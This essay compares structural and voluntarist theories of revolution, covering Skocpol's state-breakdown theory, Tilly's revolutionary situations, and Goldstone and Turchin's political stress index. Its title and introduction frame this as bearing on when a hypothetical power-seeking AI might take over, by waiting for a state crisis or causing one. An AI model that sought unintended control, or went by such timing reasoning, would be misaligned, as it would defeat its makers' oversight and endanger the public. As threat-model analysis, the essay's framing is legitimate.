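# Do Crises or Revolutionaries Make Revolutions Succeed? Structural and Voluntarist Theories, and What They Imply for the Timing of an AI Takeover

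## What it means for a revolution to succeed, and what the two sides claim

A revolution is a forcible change in who controls a state, in which people outside the government play a large part. The usual examples are France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China between 1911 and 1949. Historians and social scientists have argued about the causes of revolutions for more than two centuries, and much of the argument is between structural and voluntarist theories. Structural theorists hold that revolutions succeed when a state breaks down under pressures that no revolutionary controls, such as debt, defeat in war or conflict with its own upper class. Voluntarist theorists credit deliberate action, and point to leaders, organizations and ideas that win followers. The disagreement matters for judging when a government is in danger, including from a hypothetical power-seeking AI (an AI system that tries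 to gain control its makers did not intend it to have). Such a system might have to wait for a crisis, or it might be able to cause one.

### Which upheavals count

Testing either theory requires a definition of success, and scholars disagree about that too. The American sociologist Theda Skocpol, whose 1979 book *States and Social Revolutions* set the terms of the modern debate, studied social revolutions, which she defined as "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures", accompanied and partly carried out by revolts from below. In *France, Russia, China* (1976), she had counted only a handful of such successes in all of history, with the three countries in the title as the clearest cases.

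A political revolution changes the rulers and the institutions of government but leaves the class order roughly as it was. In July 1830, Parisians drove out King Charles X. France got a new king and a more liberal constitution, but the propertied classes kept their property.

In a coup, people already inside the state, usually army officers, replace those at the top. *Theories of Revolution Reconsidered* (Aya, 1979) describes the customary military coup as a rotation of cliques that leaves power and privilege where they were. A local rebellion may be far bloodier, but if peasants burn the tax office and don't try to take the capital, the same people still control the state. A civil war splits the country between armed sides and can end with the old government still in charge.

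Skocpol's definition has a drawback. The sociologist Colin Beck points out in *Revolutions Against the State* that a scholar who studies only social revolutions has trouble with attempts that failed or changed little. Aya objects to any definition based on results because it leaves out the losers, and he thinks a definition based on intentions is no better. His example is Mexico, where a group of wealthy liberals rebelled in 1910 to stop a dictator's re-election. Some of them looked for allies among villagers who were defending their land against commercial plantations, and that alliance set off an agrarian revolution in which between one and two million people died. At the start, neither the liberals nor the villagers saw themselves as enemies of the whole social order.

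### A revolutionary situation without a revolutionary outcome

In *European Revolutions, 1492–1992* (1993), the American sociologist Charles Tilly avoided the problem by splitting the definition in two. A revolutionary situation exists when two or more blocs make incompatible claims to control the state and each has substantial support. Tilly took this idea from Leon Trotsky, who called it "dual power" in his history of the Russian Revolution. A revolutionary outcome is an actual transfer of state power to a new ruling coalition. A full revolution needs both, and the new rulers must hold power for some time, "say at least a month".

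France in 1871 had a revolutionary situation without a revolutionary outcome. The country had just lost a war with Prussia. In March the national government sent troops to seize cannon from the National Guard, the Paris citizen militia. Soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, and the government withdrew to Versailles. Parisians elected a council, the Commune, which ran the city until late May. For about ten weeks France had two governments, each with followers and armed men, but the Commune never controlled the French state. The Versailles government rebuilt a loyal army, partly from prisoners of war released by Prussia, and that army retook Paris and killed thousands of people in a week.

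The Commune's fate fits Tilly's list of what turns a revolutionary situation into a revolutionary outcome: members of the ruling group defect, the challengers acquire armed force, the regime's troops change sides or stand aside, and the challengers take over the state apparatus. The troops' refusal in March looked like the third, but it did not last. Tilly thinks most revolutionary situations end similarly, with the old rulers back in control or a few challengers co-opted and the rest repressed.

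The same two concepts help distinguish other upheavals. A coup can transfer power with hardly any split in the country, whereas a civil war always involves a deep split and may not transfer power. Tilly is willing to call a civil war a revolution if power changes hands. He treats these distinctions as matters of degree, so a coup can escape its makers' control and a revolt can grow into something much larger.

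In the strict sense, a revolution succeeds when it produces a revolutionary outcome, whether or not the victors go on to do what they promised. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, notes that revolutionaries aim to gain power and then use it to change society, and that scholars have written far more about the first aim.

Tilly acknowledges that one of his conditions for a revolutionary situation, that the rulers are unable or unwilling to suppress their rivals, is true by definition. Rulers who suppress their rivals at once never face a rival government. A theorist who says that every successful revolution began with a weak state may therefore be repeating the definition. To make an empirical claim, the theorist needs a sign of weakness that was visible before the revolt, such as unpaid troops, a lost war or a treasury that cannot borrow.

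The phrase "unable or unwilling" also obscures much of the dispute. A government that cannot pay its soldiers is unable, and a structural theorist can readily explain how it got that way. Soldiers who are paid and armed but still refuse to shoot are unwilling, and somebody may have persuaded them to refuse.

### What each side claims

Four terms recur in this debate:

- Structure means the conditions that nobody in the struggle chose and nobody can change quickly: the tax system, the ownership of land, the size of the population, the strength of neighbouring states.
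- Agency is the capacity of people and groups to make choices that alter what happens.
- Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on choices or events that the earlier conditions did not settle. It is broader than agency, because a fog or a general's illness can decide a battle without anyone having chosen it.
- An opening is a period in which a regime is unusually weak, so that a challenge which would normally fail might succeed. A regime can be that weak while no rival is claiming its place, so an opening can come and go without a revolutionary situation.

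The motto of structural theorists is "revolutions are not made; they come," which Skocpol borrowed for her 1979 book from Wendell Phillips, a nineteenth-century American campaigner against slavery. In her 1976 article, she wrote that nobody ever deliberately chose a social revolution and that societies only "backed into" them. She thought leaders could greatly affect events, but only once the administration and the army had broken down.

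Phillips fits poorly among the structuralists. He spoke the line in defence of his own movement, whose opponents sneered at its lectures and meetings as mere noise. Just before it, he told his listeners that wherever they met a dozen earnest men pledged to a new idea, they had met the beginning of a revolution. He then compared a revolution to an oak that grows out of the past, but his speech still places agitators near the beginning.

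Voluntarists emphasize agency, though the more careful ones do not deny that structure matters. The political theorist John Dunn set out their position in *Up the people* (Times Higher Education, 1995), a review of Skocpol's later essays. He argues that revolutions plainly involve will, daring and strategic insight, which depend on the beliefs and abilities of particular people and cannot be reduced to facts about the economy or the state. He warns against treating the opportunity for a revolution as the revolution itself. The guerrilla leader Che Guevara, a much bolder voluntarist, held that a small armed band need not wait for the right conditions, because its fighting can help create them.

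Scholars usually divide the history of this argument into generations, a scheme that the American sociologist Jack Goldstone made standard. In the 1920s and 1930s, Lyford Edwards, Crane Brinton and others wrote "natural histories" of revolution, which looked for stages common to every case; Brinton compared the process to a fever. In the 1960s, James Davies, Ted Gurr and other theorists explained revolt by popular anger, above all among people whose lives fall short of what they have come to expect. Aya thought this explained little. He wrote that grievances are to revolt as oxygen is to fire, and that changes in the oxygen content of the air do not explain why fires break out. Skocpol and other structural theorists of the 1970s focused on states and classes instead. From the 1990s, a fourth generation brought leadership, ideology and coalitions back in. Beissinger thinks it discarded too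 much structure and wants to combine the two approaches. Korotayev, Grinin and colleagues (2024), in *The Fifth Generation of Revolution Studies. Part I*, argue that a fifth generation already exists, which uses worldwide databases of revolutionary events and statistical methods; Beissinger considers it too early to say what a fifth generation would be. The scheme is useful but too neat, as Beck and Ritter complain in *Beyond Generations*. Beck points to a general structural theory of revolution published in 1938, the same year as Brinton's book.

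### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The two sides often talk past each other because "crises cause revolutions" can mean several things. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- Necessity: no revolution succeeds unless the state was already in crisis.
- Sufficiency: once the state is in crisis the government falls, whoever its opponents are and whatever they say.
- Changed odds: once the state is in crisis, skilled leaders and persuasive messages make success more likely.

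The necessity claim and the changed-odds claim are compatible, and Skocpol came close to holding both in 1976. She did not think a crisis of the state was sufficient, since her explanation also required widespread peasant revolts and a political movement among marginal members of the elite. Taken strictly, the sufficiency claim and the changed-odds claim are incompatible, because if every crisis brings the government down, no leader can improve the odds. So a critic who shows that Lenin made a difference in 1917 has weakened the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim. In much of the dispute between the two sides, one person attacks sufficiency while another defends necessity.

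The evidence for the two claims comes from different places. The table below sorts countries by whether the state was in crisis and whether it faced a skilled movement, meaning one with capable leaders, an organization and a message that attracts people.

| | Skilled movement | No skilled movement |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Success fits nearly every theory and settles little. Frequent failure counts against sufficiency. | Regular success supports sufficiency. If success is much rarer here than with a skilled movement, that supports changed odds. |
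| No crisis | Success counts against necessity. Repeated failure by able movements is the best support necessity can get. | Everyone expects the government to survive. Success here would embarrass both sides. |

Most famous revolutions sit in the top left cell. Russia in 1917 had both a disintegrating army and the Bolsheviks, so it fits the structural and voluntarist theories about equally well, and more cases like it would not help us choose between them. Russia in 1905 is more useful. Defeat by Japan had discredited the state and its finances were in ruins, yet the tsar kept his throne, which is evidence against the claim that such a crisis is sufficient for a revolution to succeed. A structural theorist can reply that the crisis of 1905 was too mild, and may well be right, but the reply needs a measure of severity that does not depend on knowing who won.

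Cases of an able movement facing a stable state could do the most to settle the necessity claim, but they are also the hardest to find. A movement that the police break up in its first month leaves historians little evidence. Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* (2001), a study of revolutionary movements during the Cold War, opens with a plea from the political scientist William Lipsky to examine "failed revolutions" and "revolutions that never took place" alongside the successful ones. Skocpol did part of this by comparing her three successful revolutions with failed ones in Russia in 1905 and Prussia in 1848.

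Strict necessity and sufficiency are probably unrealistic standards. Tilly compares revolutions to traffic jams. Dense fog is enough to cause a jam on one road and a stalled car on another. Each cause works in a regular way, but no list of conditions covers every jam. Beissinger likewise recommends thinking in probabilities. The cells of the table then hold success rates, and the useful questions are how much higher the rates are in the top row than in the bottom, and how much a skilled movement raises them within each row.

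The end of the First World War offers some evidence on the difference between the rows. Every country that had fought faced challenges from groups that had earlier supported the war effort, and Tilly finds that these challenges were more serious where the country's losses were greater. Only Russia and Germany, which the war had damaged badly, entered fully revolutionary situations. Italy came close, with factory occupations and a fast-growing fascist movement, while trouble was progressively milder in France, Britain and the United States. We would expect this pattern if crisis plays a large part in causing revolutions. But the comparison covers only a handful of countries, and Tilly says that his book illustrates its arguments and does not prove them. The comparison also concerns revolutionary situations, so it cannot show what decides whether power changes hands, and it does not separate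 the strength of each country's revolutionaries from the damage the war had done.

The table's labels are also hard to assign reliably. Observers tend to call a movement skilled after it has won and a state weak after it has fallen, and both habits push cases into the top left cell. More seriously, a movement may itself move a country from the bottom row to the top. Strikes can empty a treasury, and a campaign aimed at conscripts can badly weaken an army that was sound a year before. A researcher who looks only at the final weeks will record a state in crisis and count the case in favour of necessity, even though the movement caused the crisis. To avoid this error, the researcher needs dates for the first signs of breakdown and the first serious mobilization, and some reason to think that the breakdown would have come without the movement. Structural theorists have a strong answer for the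 classic cases, because the pressure on those states came largely from foreign rivals whom no domestic revolutionary controlled.

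## How foreign pressure and peasant revolt bring down a state: Skocpol's theory

Foreign rivals matter so much to Skocpol because of the kind of country she studied, which she calls an agrarian bureaucracy. In such a country most people farm, a monarch governs through officials and an army, and landlords run the countryside. The monarch needs the landlords' help to raise taxes and keep order, and the landlords need the monarch's soldiers to help them collect rents. France, Russia, China, Prussia and Japan all fit this description. Peasants in all five resented landlords and tax collectors, and often rebelled, yet only France, Russia and China had social revolutions.

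Her explanation is a chain of causes:

1. A stronger or more modern foreign power threatens the state or defeats it in war.
2. The ruler needs more money and a better army, and tries to reform taxes or landholding.
3. The reform would cost the landed upper class money or privileges. If landowners hold strong positions inside the government, they block it.
4. The conflict paralyses the administration, and the army stops obeying orders.
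5. Peasants, who no longer fear the troops, attack the landlords. They can do this on their own only where villages manage their own affairs and landlords do not supervise them from day to day.

The first four steps cause the state to break down. Without the fifth, Skocpol would expect the elite to quarrel for a while and mostly the same people to still own the land afterward.

### The chain in France, Russia and China

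Eighteenth-century France had to compete with Austria and Prussia on land and with Britain at sea. Its kings could not tax efficiently, partly because of high courts called parlements. The king could not dismiss the judges, who had bought their offices. They were rich owners of land and feudal rights, and they repeatedly blocked tax reform. By the time France had helped the Americans win their independence, the crown could find no more lenders. In 1787 the finance minister, Calonne, tried to get round the parlements by summoning an Assembly of Notables, which resisted him too. His successor, Brienne, tried to override the parlements. The upper classes united against him, crowds demonstrated, and army officers were unwilling to use force. Skocpol thinks the officers held back mainly because nearly all came from the privileged classes that the parlements were defending.

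The king then agreed to call the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. Disobedience soon spread to ordinary soldiers. The army lodged its men with civilian families and sent rural recruits home for the harvest, so soldiers heard what civilians were hearing. Many of the Gardes Françaises, a royal regiment in Paris, had married working women there, and they joined the revolution in July 1789.

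French peasants owned about a third of the land and farmed most of the rest as tenants. Their villages managed the common fields, while the lords relied on the king's officials to protect them by force. Those officials abandoned their posts in the summer of 1789. Bread riots grew into attacks on the lords' estates, where rioters went for the deeds that recorded feudal dues and left the valuables alone. The revolution's leaders in the towns had not planned this, and many of them owned rights to feudal dues themselves. But Skocpol notes that their speeches encouraged peasants to blame an "aristocratic plot", so even in her account persuasion helped direct the revolt against the lords.

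Russia had no equivalent of the parlements. Most of its officials lived on their salaries and had few ties to the land, and in 1861 they freed the serfs at the nobles' expense. From the 1890s the government industrialized the country quickly. Skocpol thinks Russia might have followed Germany's path if it could have stayed out of the First World War, but it depended on Western loans and belonged to the European alliance system. Years of defeat then broke the army, even though landowners had not obstructed the state. By 1917 the city garrisons were full of tired new recruits who would not put down an uprising.

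Russian villages were ready for revolt because the settlement of 1861 had strengthened the commune, which held land collectively and largely ran itself. A later reform meant to break up the communes had moved only about a tenth of peasant families onto separate farms by 1917. Skocpol cites a count of peasant disturbances that year, with 4,954 directed against landlords, 324 against richer peasants, 235 against the government and 211 against the clergy.

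In the middle of the nineteenth century, China's Qing dynasty could not defeat the Taiping Rebellion alone, and the provincial gentry who raised armies to do so also took over much of the tax collection. After losing a war with Japan in 1895, the government could no longer cover its foreign debts and military costs. It tried reforms, but the gentry took control of each new institution, including the provincial assemblies. In 1911 the government decided to buy a railway in Sichuan in which local gentry had invested heavily. The gentry rebelled, and military governors and assembly leaders declared one province after another independent.

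The fifth step did not follow in China for more than thirty years. Chinese villagers lived in market districts where the gentry controlled the militias and poor relief, so they could not easily act against their landlords. After the Nationalists drove it out of the cities in 1927, the Communist Party retreated to remote border areas and built an army, sometimes with the help of bandits. In the 1940s that army protected villagers in north China while they seized land. Skocpol believes this protection mattered more than anything the party taught them.

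### Where the chain broke

In the contrast cases, Japan and Prussia, the third step was missing. Japan's reformers in the 1860s faced Western powers with much better weapons, but they were officials without large estates to defend, so they could push through changes that hurt the old upper class. Prussia's crisis came with its defeat by Napoleon in 1806. The king began political, social and military reforms with the partial consent of the ruling classes, as Richard Lowenthal (1981) summarizes Skocpol's argument in *The New York Review of Books*.

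When revolution broke out in Prussia in 1848, the king hesitated for about a year while revolutionaries demonstrated and debated. But peasants did not revolt on the great estates east of the river Elbe, because landlords there supervised their workers closely. Those estates supplied both the officers and the men of the army that crushed the revolution in 1849.

| Case | Foreign pressure | Landed elites could block reform | State lost control of its forces | Villages could revolt alone | Result |
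|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | Costly wars, mainly with Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social revolution |
| Russia, 1905 | Defeat by Japan | No | No | Yes | Tsar survived |
| Russia, 1917 | First World War | No | Yes | Yes | Social revolution |
| China, from 1911 | Invasions, debts and indemnities | Yes | Yes | No | Social revolution, completed in 1949 |
| Japan, 1860s | Threats from Western powers | No | No | Not relevant | Reform from above |
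| Prussia, 1806 | Defeat by Napoleon | No | No | No | Reform from above |
| Prussia, 1848 | No recent war | Not relevant | No | No | Army crushed the revolt |

The rows for Russia show a weakness in the theory. Obstructive landowners explain the breakdown in France and China but not in Russia, and Lowenthal notes that Skocpol admits this. Blocked reform is therefore one route to breakdown, and catastrophic war is another. Skocpol explains the difference between 1905 and 1917 by the size of the war. The war with Japan was short and far away, and a peace treaty freed troops to come home and restore order. She also points to the "skillful tactics" of the tsar's government, which promised liberal reforms to buy time and later withdrew most of them. The government's choice of tactics therefore helped decide the outcome.

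### What is left for revolutionaries to do

Skocpol called her approach "resolutely non-voluntarist". *Happy Anniversary?* (Lawson, 2019) explains that she meant scholars should look past the aims of any person or party and study the relations between states, classes and governments. The people who began these revolutions mostly wanted something other than revolution. French judges wanted to keep their privileges, the Sichuan gentry wanted to protect an investment, and peasants wanted to stop paying dues.

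Because Skocpol thought leaders could matter only after a breakdown, she believed the revolutionary parties' main work was rebuilding the state. The Jacobins in France were mostly lawyers, minor officials and other professionals, and the Bolshevik and Chinese Communist leaders were largely university-educated. Skocpol thinks such people were well suited to this work because they had always looked to the state for careers and for national renewal. Whoever won had to build a loyal army or party, restore order and accept the peasants' gains. Groups closely tied to landowners, such as Alexander Kerensky's government in Russia and the Nationalists in China, could not do all of this. In each country the winners created a larger and more centralized state than the one that had fallen, though it was not always the state they had wanted. Lenin wrote in 1917 that the state would begin to wither away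 under workers' rule, but within a few years his party was running an enormous bureaucracy.

Ideology has little place in this account. After criticism from the historian William Sewell, Skocpol accepted that she had given it too little weight, as Quinn recounts in *First Responses*.

### Did she choose the cases that fit?

Every cause in the chain could be common in countries that never had a revolution. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates this problem using studies of economic growth. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico saw fast growth and labour repression in all five, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, labour repression explained almost none of the variation in growth.

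She credits Skocpol with using contrast cases to test the links about landed elites and villages, but finds none that test the first link, from foreign threat to revolutionary crisis. France was arguably the most powerful country in the world in the 1780s, and its neighbours were surely more threatened than it was.

Geddes then ran her own test on nine Latin American countries, including Mexico, Peru and Bolivia. She judged that all nine had independent landed elites and fairly autonomous villages. She treated defeat in a war that brought invasion or loss of territory as a sign of severe threat, and looked for a revolution within twenty years. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution in that time, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

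This is good evidence against the claim that foreign defeat, together with the right social structure, is sufficient for revolution. It is weaker evidence on whether defeat makes revolution more likely. The nine countries had roughly 1,500 years of independent history between them, of which about 160 fall within twenty years after a defeat. One revolution occurred in those 160 years and two in the remaining 1,300 or so, a rate about four times as high after defeat. The comparison rests on a single case, Bolivia, so the difference may be luck. Still, Geddes's figures weakly support Skocpol on whether defeat raises the odds.

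Skocpol's defenders have two further replies. Her 1976 article concerns countries that had escaped colonization and economic dependence, which excludes most of Latin America. The test also depends on how autonomous the villages were, which Geddes concedes is open to dispute. But if the first reply is right, the theory covers only a few old monarchies and cannot teach us much about other revolutions. Skocpol called for tests on new cases, and Lawson notes that in later work she plainly meant the importance of foreign pressure and unstable states to apply more widely. He also thinks her contrast cases were too unlike the successful revolutions to isolate a cause.

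Selecting successful revolutions matters less if the claim is only that state breakdown is necessary, because any exception would be a successful revolution without state breakdown. Iran became an awkward case for the theory within months of the book's publication in 1979, because the shah fell without losing a war. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that debates about selection bias sometimes stall over misunderstandings about which outcome is being studied, and this is partly true of the dispute over Skocpol.

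Michael Burawoy, a British Marxist sociologist, raised a different objection to Skocpol's method in 1989 by comparing it with Trotsky's. Skocpol looked for causes shared by past revolutions, whereas Trotsky started with a theory and used it to predict. After 1905 Trotsky reasoned that foreign investment had brought large modern factories to Russia, a backward farming country, and so had given it a concentrated working class and a weak business class. He concluded that Russian workers might take power before workers in richer countries. Burawoy thought Trotsky's method was better science because its prediction could have proved wrong.

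Trotsky's prediction is a weaker test than it looks. He helped to lead the seizure of power he had predicted. He had also predicted that a workers' government in Russia could not last without successful revolutions in the West, but it lasted for half a century after his death without them. It is also unclear whether his theory is structural. According to Blackledge, in *Leon Trotsky's Contribution to the Marxist Theory of History*, detractors tend to call Trotsky a determinist and admirers tend to defend him as a voluntarist.

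### China and the missing condition

China is the hardest of the three cases for Skocpol's theory because it had a revolution without one of her two main conditions. In *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution*, the philosopher Daniel Little argues that the Communist Party's strategy and organization were vital to its victory, that several outcomes were possible, and that the conditions she identified were not sufficient. With thirty-five years' hindsight, he calls her comparative method a "failed experiment".

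Skocpol anticipated part of this. She wrote that the Chinese Revolution, at least in its last stages, looked more like an elite-led movement than the French or Russian Revolutions did. She traced the difference to the villages, where peasants could not revolt on their own and the Communist Party had to mobilize them. Japan's invasion in 1937, which no Chinese party chose, also took the cities from which the Nationalists drew most of their revenue.

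This is still a large concession, because village autonomy is a structural condition in her theory, and in north China the party used its own army as a substitute for it. The collapse of the state in 1911, ten years before the party was founded, created the opening, but the party made possible a peasant revolt that would probably not have happened otherwise.

### Who won in Russia

Russia in 1917 allows a finer test of the theory because power changed hands twice. In February, strikes and bread riots in Petrograd, the capital, turned into a revolution when the garrison mutinied. Lenin was in Switzerland and Trotsky was in New York. No party had planned the tsar's fall, and Skocpol's account fits it well.

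The October revolution seems to have depended more on particular leaders. The Provisional Government kept fighting the war and put off land reform. Lenin returned in April and pressed his party to refuse it support and demand that power pass to the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. Many Bolsheviks thought this reckless. By September the party had majorities in the soviets of Petrograd and Moscow, and Lenin wanted an armed seizure of power at once. The party's Central Committee hesitated for weeks before voting ten to two in favour. Trotsky, who directed the takeover, later wrote in his diary that it would not have happened if both he and Lenin had been absent. He was not a neutral witness, but the committee's hesitation supports his claim.

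Lawson concludes that voluntarist factors reappear in Skocpol's own cases, and that the Bolsheviks did to some extent make the revolution. Skocpol's best reply is that the structure had already limited who could win. Any government that resisted the peasants' land seizures would fail, which ruled out Kerensky and the generals. But that condition did not rule out the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, who also wanted the land redistributed. They won the most votes in the national election of November 1917, and the Bolsheviks took about a quarter. The Bolsheviks closed the elected assembly by force in January 1918.

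Jeff Goodwin, a former student of Skocpol's, defends her by arguing that critics often attack claims she did not make. In her 1979 book, she presented state breakdown and peasant revolts as sufficient for the onset of a social-revolutionary situation in the three countries she studied, but she did not claim that they determined which party would rule. On that reading, October 1917 does not refute her, since the tsar had fallen in February and peasants were seizing estates by the spring, months before Lenin's party took power.

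Lawson's other example, Germany after its defeat in 1918, also fits this narrower reading. He counts 1919 and 1923 as failures of Skocpol's theory, because conditions looked favourable and no revolution succeeded. The emperor fell, but there was no general peasant revolt, and the new government found enough armed men to crush the radicals in the cities. If a social revolution requires both state breakdown and rural revolt, we would expect Germany to change regime without having one.

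## Measuring the pressure on a state: Goldstone's theory and its forecasts

Skocpol assumed that peasants always had plenty of grievances and rebelled when the state could no longer stop them. Jack Goldstone, who studied under her at Harvard in the late 1970s, doubted that grievances were so constant. Wages and rents rise and fall over the centuries, so he expected ordinary people to be readier to revolt at some times than at others. He also noticed that revolutions come in clusters. Revolts broke out across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and another series began in the late eighteenth. Foolish kings and costly wars could explain a single collapse, but probably not so many at once.

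In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) describes how he settled on population growth as the common cause of revolutions and rebellions. He found that population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major one between 1500 and 1900. It hardly grew from about 1450 to 1550 and from 1660 to 1760, when Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China had no such upheavals. The quiet periods matter more as evidence, because if population had always been growing, growth would have preceded every revolution whether or not it caused any of them. But there are only two quiet periods, and the second is quiet only if we leave out England's change of king in 1688.

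### How more people can weaken a state

Goldstone's demographic-structural theory begins with a farming country whose population grows faster than its harvests. Food prices rise, which affects the government, the upper class and everyone else at about the same time.

The government has to pay for a larger army at higher prices, while many of its taxes are fixed sums that don't rise with prices. Its attempts to raise new revenue meet resistance. The upper class grows too, partly because more of its children survive and partly because some families get rich from high rents and prices. These families want titles and offices, but a government short of money can't create enough of them. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history and built on Goldstone's theory, calls this elite overproduction. Some of the disappointed claimants turn against the system.

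As a population grows, more ordinary families compete for land, which raises rents, and more workers compete for jobs, which lowers wages. Villagers who can't find work move to the cities, where protests are easier to organize. A growing population is also young, and people in their twenties are more open to radical ideas.

Skocpol sat on Goldstone's dissertation committee, which rejected his first proposal. He recalls her telling him that people "are not just passive animals who rebel when subject to population pressure". He answered that population growth affects societies through their institutions. If taxes rise with prices and the number of good positions keeps up with the number of people seeking them, the same growth should do much less harm.

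### The political stress indicator

Goldstone combined the three kinds of pressure into an index, the political stress indicator (PSI):

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, gives a version that suits modern economies:

| Factor | What it stands for | How Turchin calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential (MMP) | How ready ordinary people are to protest | (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20–29 |
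| Elite mobilization potential (EMP) | How hard members of the upper class compete with each other | (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number in the elite ÷ number of government posts) |
| State fiscal distress (SFD) | How close the state is to running out of money and support | (state debt ÷ GDP) × public distrust of the state |

A relative wage or income is the wage or income divided by GDP per person. Turchin uses relative measures because real wages can rise in a growing economy while workers' share of it shrinks. The index has no natural unit, so only its changes over time are meaningful.

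Small changes compound quickly because each factor is itself a product. If relative wages fall by a fifth, the urban share rises from 10 to 15 percent, and the share of people in their twenties rises from 16 to 20 percent, MMP is multiplied by 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.25, or about 2.3.

The same happens with the whole index. If each factor starts at 1 and all three double, the PSI rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, whereas a sum would only double, from 3 to 6. If MMP and EMP both quadruple but SFD falls to 0.05, the PSI is 4 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, below its starting value. The idea is that a rich government with a trusted army can put down hungry crowds and buy off disappointed members of the elite, and that a bankrupt government can survive for a long time if its elite is united and its people are content.

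Multiplying the three pressures is a modelling choice, however, and doesn't guarantee that they count equally. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, point out that Turchin in effect counts the size of the elite twice. In his model, the elite divides up the income that workers don't get. If the elite doubles while wages stay the same, each member's income halves and claimants per post double, so EMP rises fourfold. Changes in the elite therefore dominate the index.

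### England in 1640 and Britain in 1830

Goldstone developed the theory by studying the English Revolution, in which Parliament fought King Charles I and had him executed in 1649. Historians estimate from parish registers that England's population grew from about 2.8 million in 1541 to about 5 million a century later. Prices rose faster than the crown's income from land and parliamentary taxes, and Goldstone thinks this caused the king's money troubles more than overspending did. The crown had made inflation worse in the sixteenth century by putting less silver in its coins, but prices kept rising after it stopped doing so, which is one reason Goldstone attributes the inflation to population growth.

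Charles tried to raise money without Parliament, and in 1629 he stopped calling it. He also imposed an Anglican prayer book on the Scots, who rebelled, and he had to summon Parliament in 1640 to pay for an army. When civil war came two years later, gentlemen from the same region, the same class and sometimes the same family fought on opposite sides. Goldstone attributes this to competition for favour at every level of the elite. Farmers in the Lincolnshire Fens and the Irish also rose up, and many apprentices and small farmers supported Parliament.

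Goldstone's index for England was low and steady before the seventeenth century, climbed steeply to a peak between 1640 and 1660, and then fell. Civil war is expensive, so some of the peak may be an effect of the revolution. The rise before 1640 is better evidence of pressure on the state, and it suggests that Charles I would have had a difficult reign whatever he did, although he chose to impose a new prayer book on the Scots.

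Britain's population was growing faster than any other in Europe in the early nineteenth century, so on Goldstone's theory it should have had the same unrest as France, where a revolution overthrew the king in 1830. Britain did have a good deal of unrest, and protest data collected by Donagh Davis and Kevin Feeney suggest that radical mobilization around 1830 may have been even greater than historians had thought. But in 1832 Parliament passed the Reform Act, which gave more men the vote, and Britain had no revolution then or in 1848, when revolts spread across the continent.

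Goldstone at first attributed this to Britain's industry, which was about fifty years ahead of the rest of Europe's and was raising wages by the 1830s. Davis and Feeney replied that jobs and elite positions could not have kept up with such a fast-growing population. They argued that emigration made the difference, because Britons of all classes settled in Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand in numbers that no other European country matched. Goldstone now accepts that he gave emigration too little weight.

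Poland may be a more recent example. It had a large group of people in their twenties around 1980, when the Solidarity trade union challenged the communist government, and another around 2006, when nothing comparable happened. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that many of the second group had emigrated. Poland had joined the European Union in 2004, and the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20 to over 40 percent.

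Emigration explains fairly well why pressure fell in Britain after 1832, but less well how the government survived the crisis of 1830–32, when pressure was high. It probably helped that European governments were in better financial shape than in the previous two centuries, which Goldstone thinks is why fewer of them fell. It probably also helped that Parliament gave way on the vote, which it could have refused to do.

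### Testing the index after the fact

The best-known modern test is Turchin's study of the United States before the Civil War of 1861–65. In his model, farmland in the Northeast filled up around 1820, young people moved to the cities, and wages began to fall behind the economy. Employers kept the difference, so more people became rich, and the elite's share of the population doubled by 1860. The index reached its lowest point in 1830, started to rise after 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s.

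The fit is good, but Turchin calculated the size of the elite from wages instead of counting its members. He also found no fiscal crisis in the United States, so he treated the third factor as a constant. The case therefore cannot show that all three pressures have to coincide, and arguably it counts against the idea. A more serious problem is that the index has no term for slavery, the issue that divided the two sides.

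When Stachowiak and Pasek ran the same model on Polish data going back to 1950, the index agreed remarkably well with the fall of communism in 1989. But the same calculation made 93 percent of Poles members of the elite in the 1990s, so the model should not get much credit for dating the revolution correctly. They also found that the results depend heavily on a constant for how quickly people join the elite when wages lag. Turchin had used 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, with little explanation.

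When Stachowiak and Pasek replaced their calculated figures for the elite with actual labour statistics, which exist only for recent decades, the index showed no sign of a coming revolt. It fell slightly from 2010 on, although they note that the nationalist right and the liberal left were growing further apart and large protests were taking place.

The outcome that the index is supposed to predict also varies between studies. Oscar Ortmans and colleagues calculated the index for Britain since 1960 and found it fairly flat until 2009, then rising sharply until 2016. Goldstone counts this as a success because Britain then had a political crisis that included the vote to leave the European Union. But a referendum is much less severe than a civil war. He replies that institutions determine what form a crisis takes, and he wrote in 1991 that the United States risked a loss of influence abroad,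 not state breakdown. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nearly every country has some sort of political crisis in a given decade.

### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast published before the event is a stronger test, and Turchin made one in *Nature* in 2010. He predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe, with a peak in America around 2020. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev checked the prediction against counts of demonstrations and riots from a large international archive. Both had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. They published this check before a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

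Turchin deserves credit for this, since few people in 2010 were predicting riots in rich democracies. But he tested his own forecast, and the archive he used may be unreliable. Stachowiak and Pasek found that its figures for strikes in Poland after communism differed greatly from official ones. And the test covered only countries where he expected trouble. If protest also grew where the index was low, as it seems to have done in Poland, something else may have caused the increase. No western government fell to a revolution in those years, and he had not predicted that one would.

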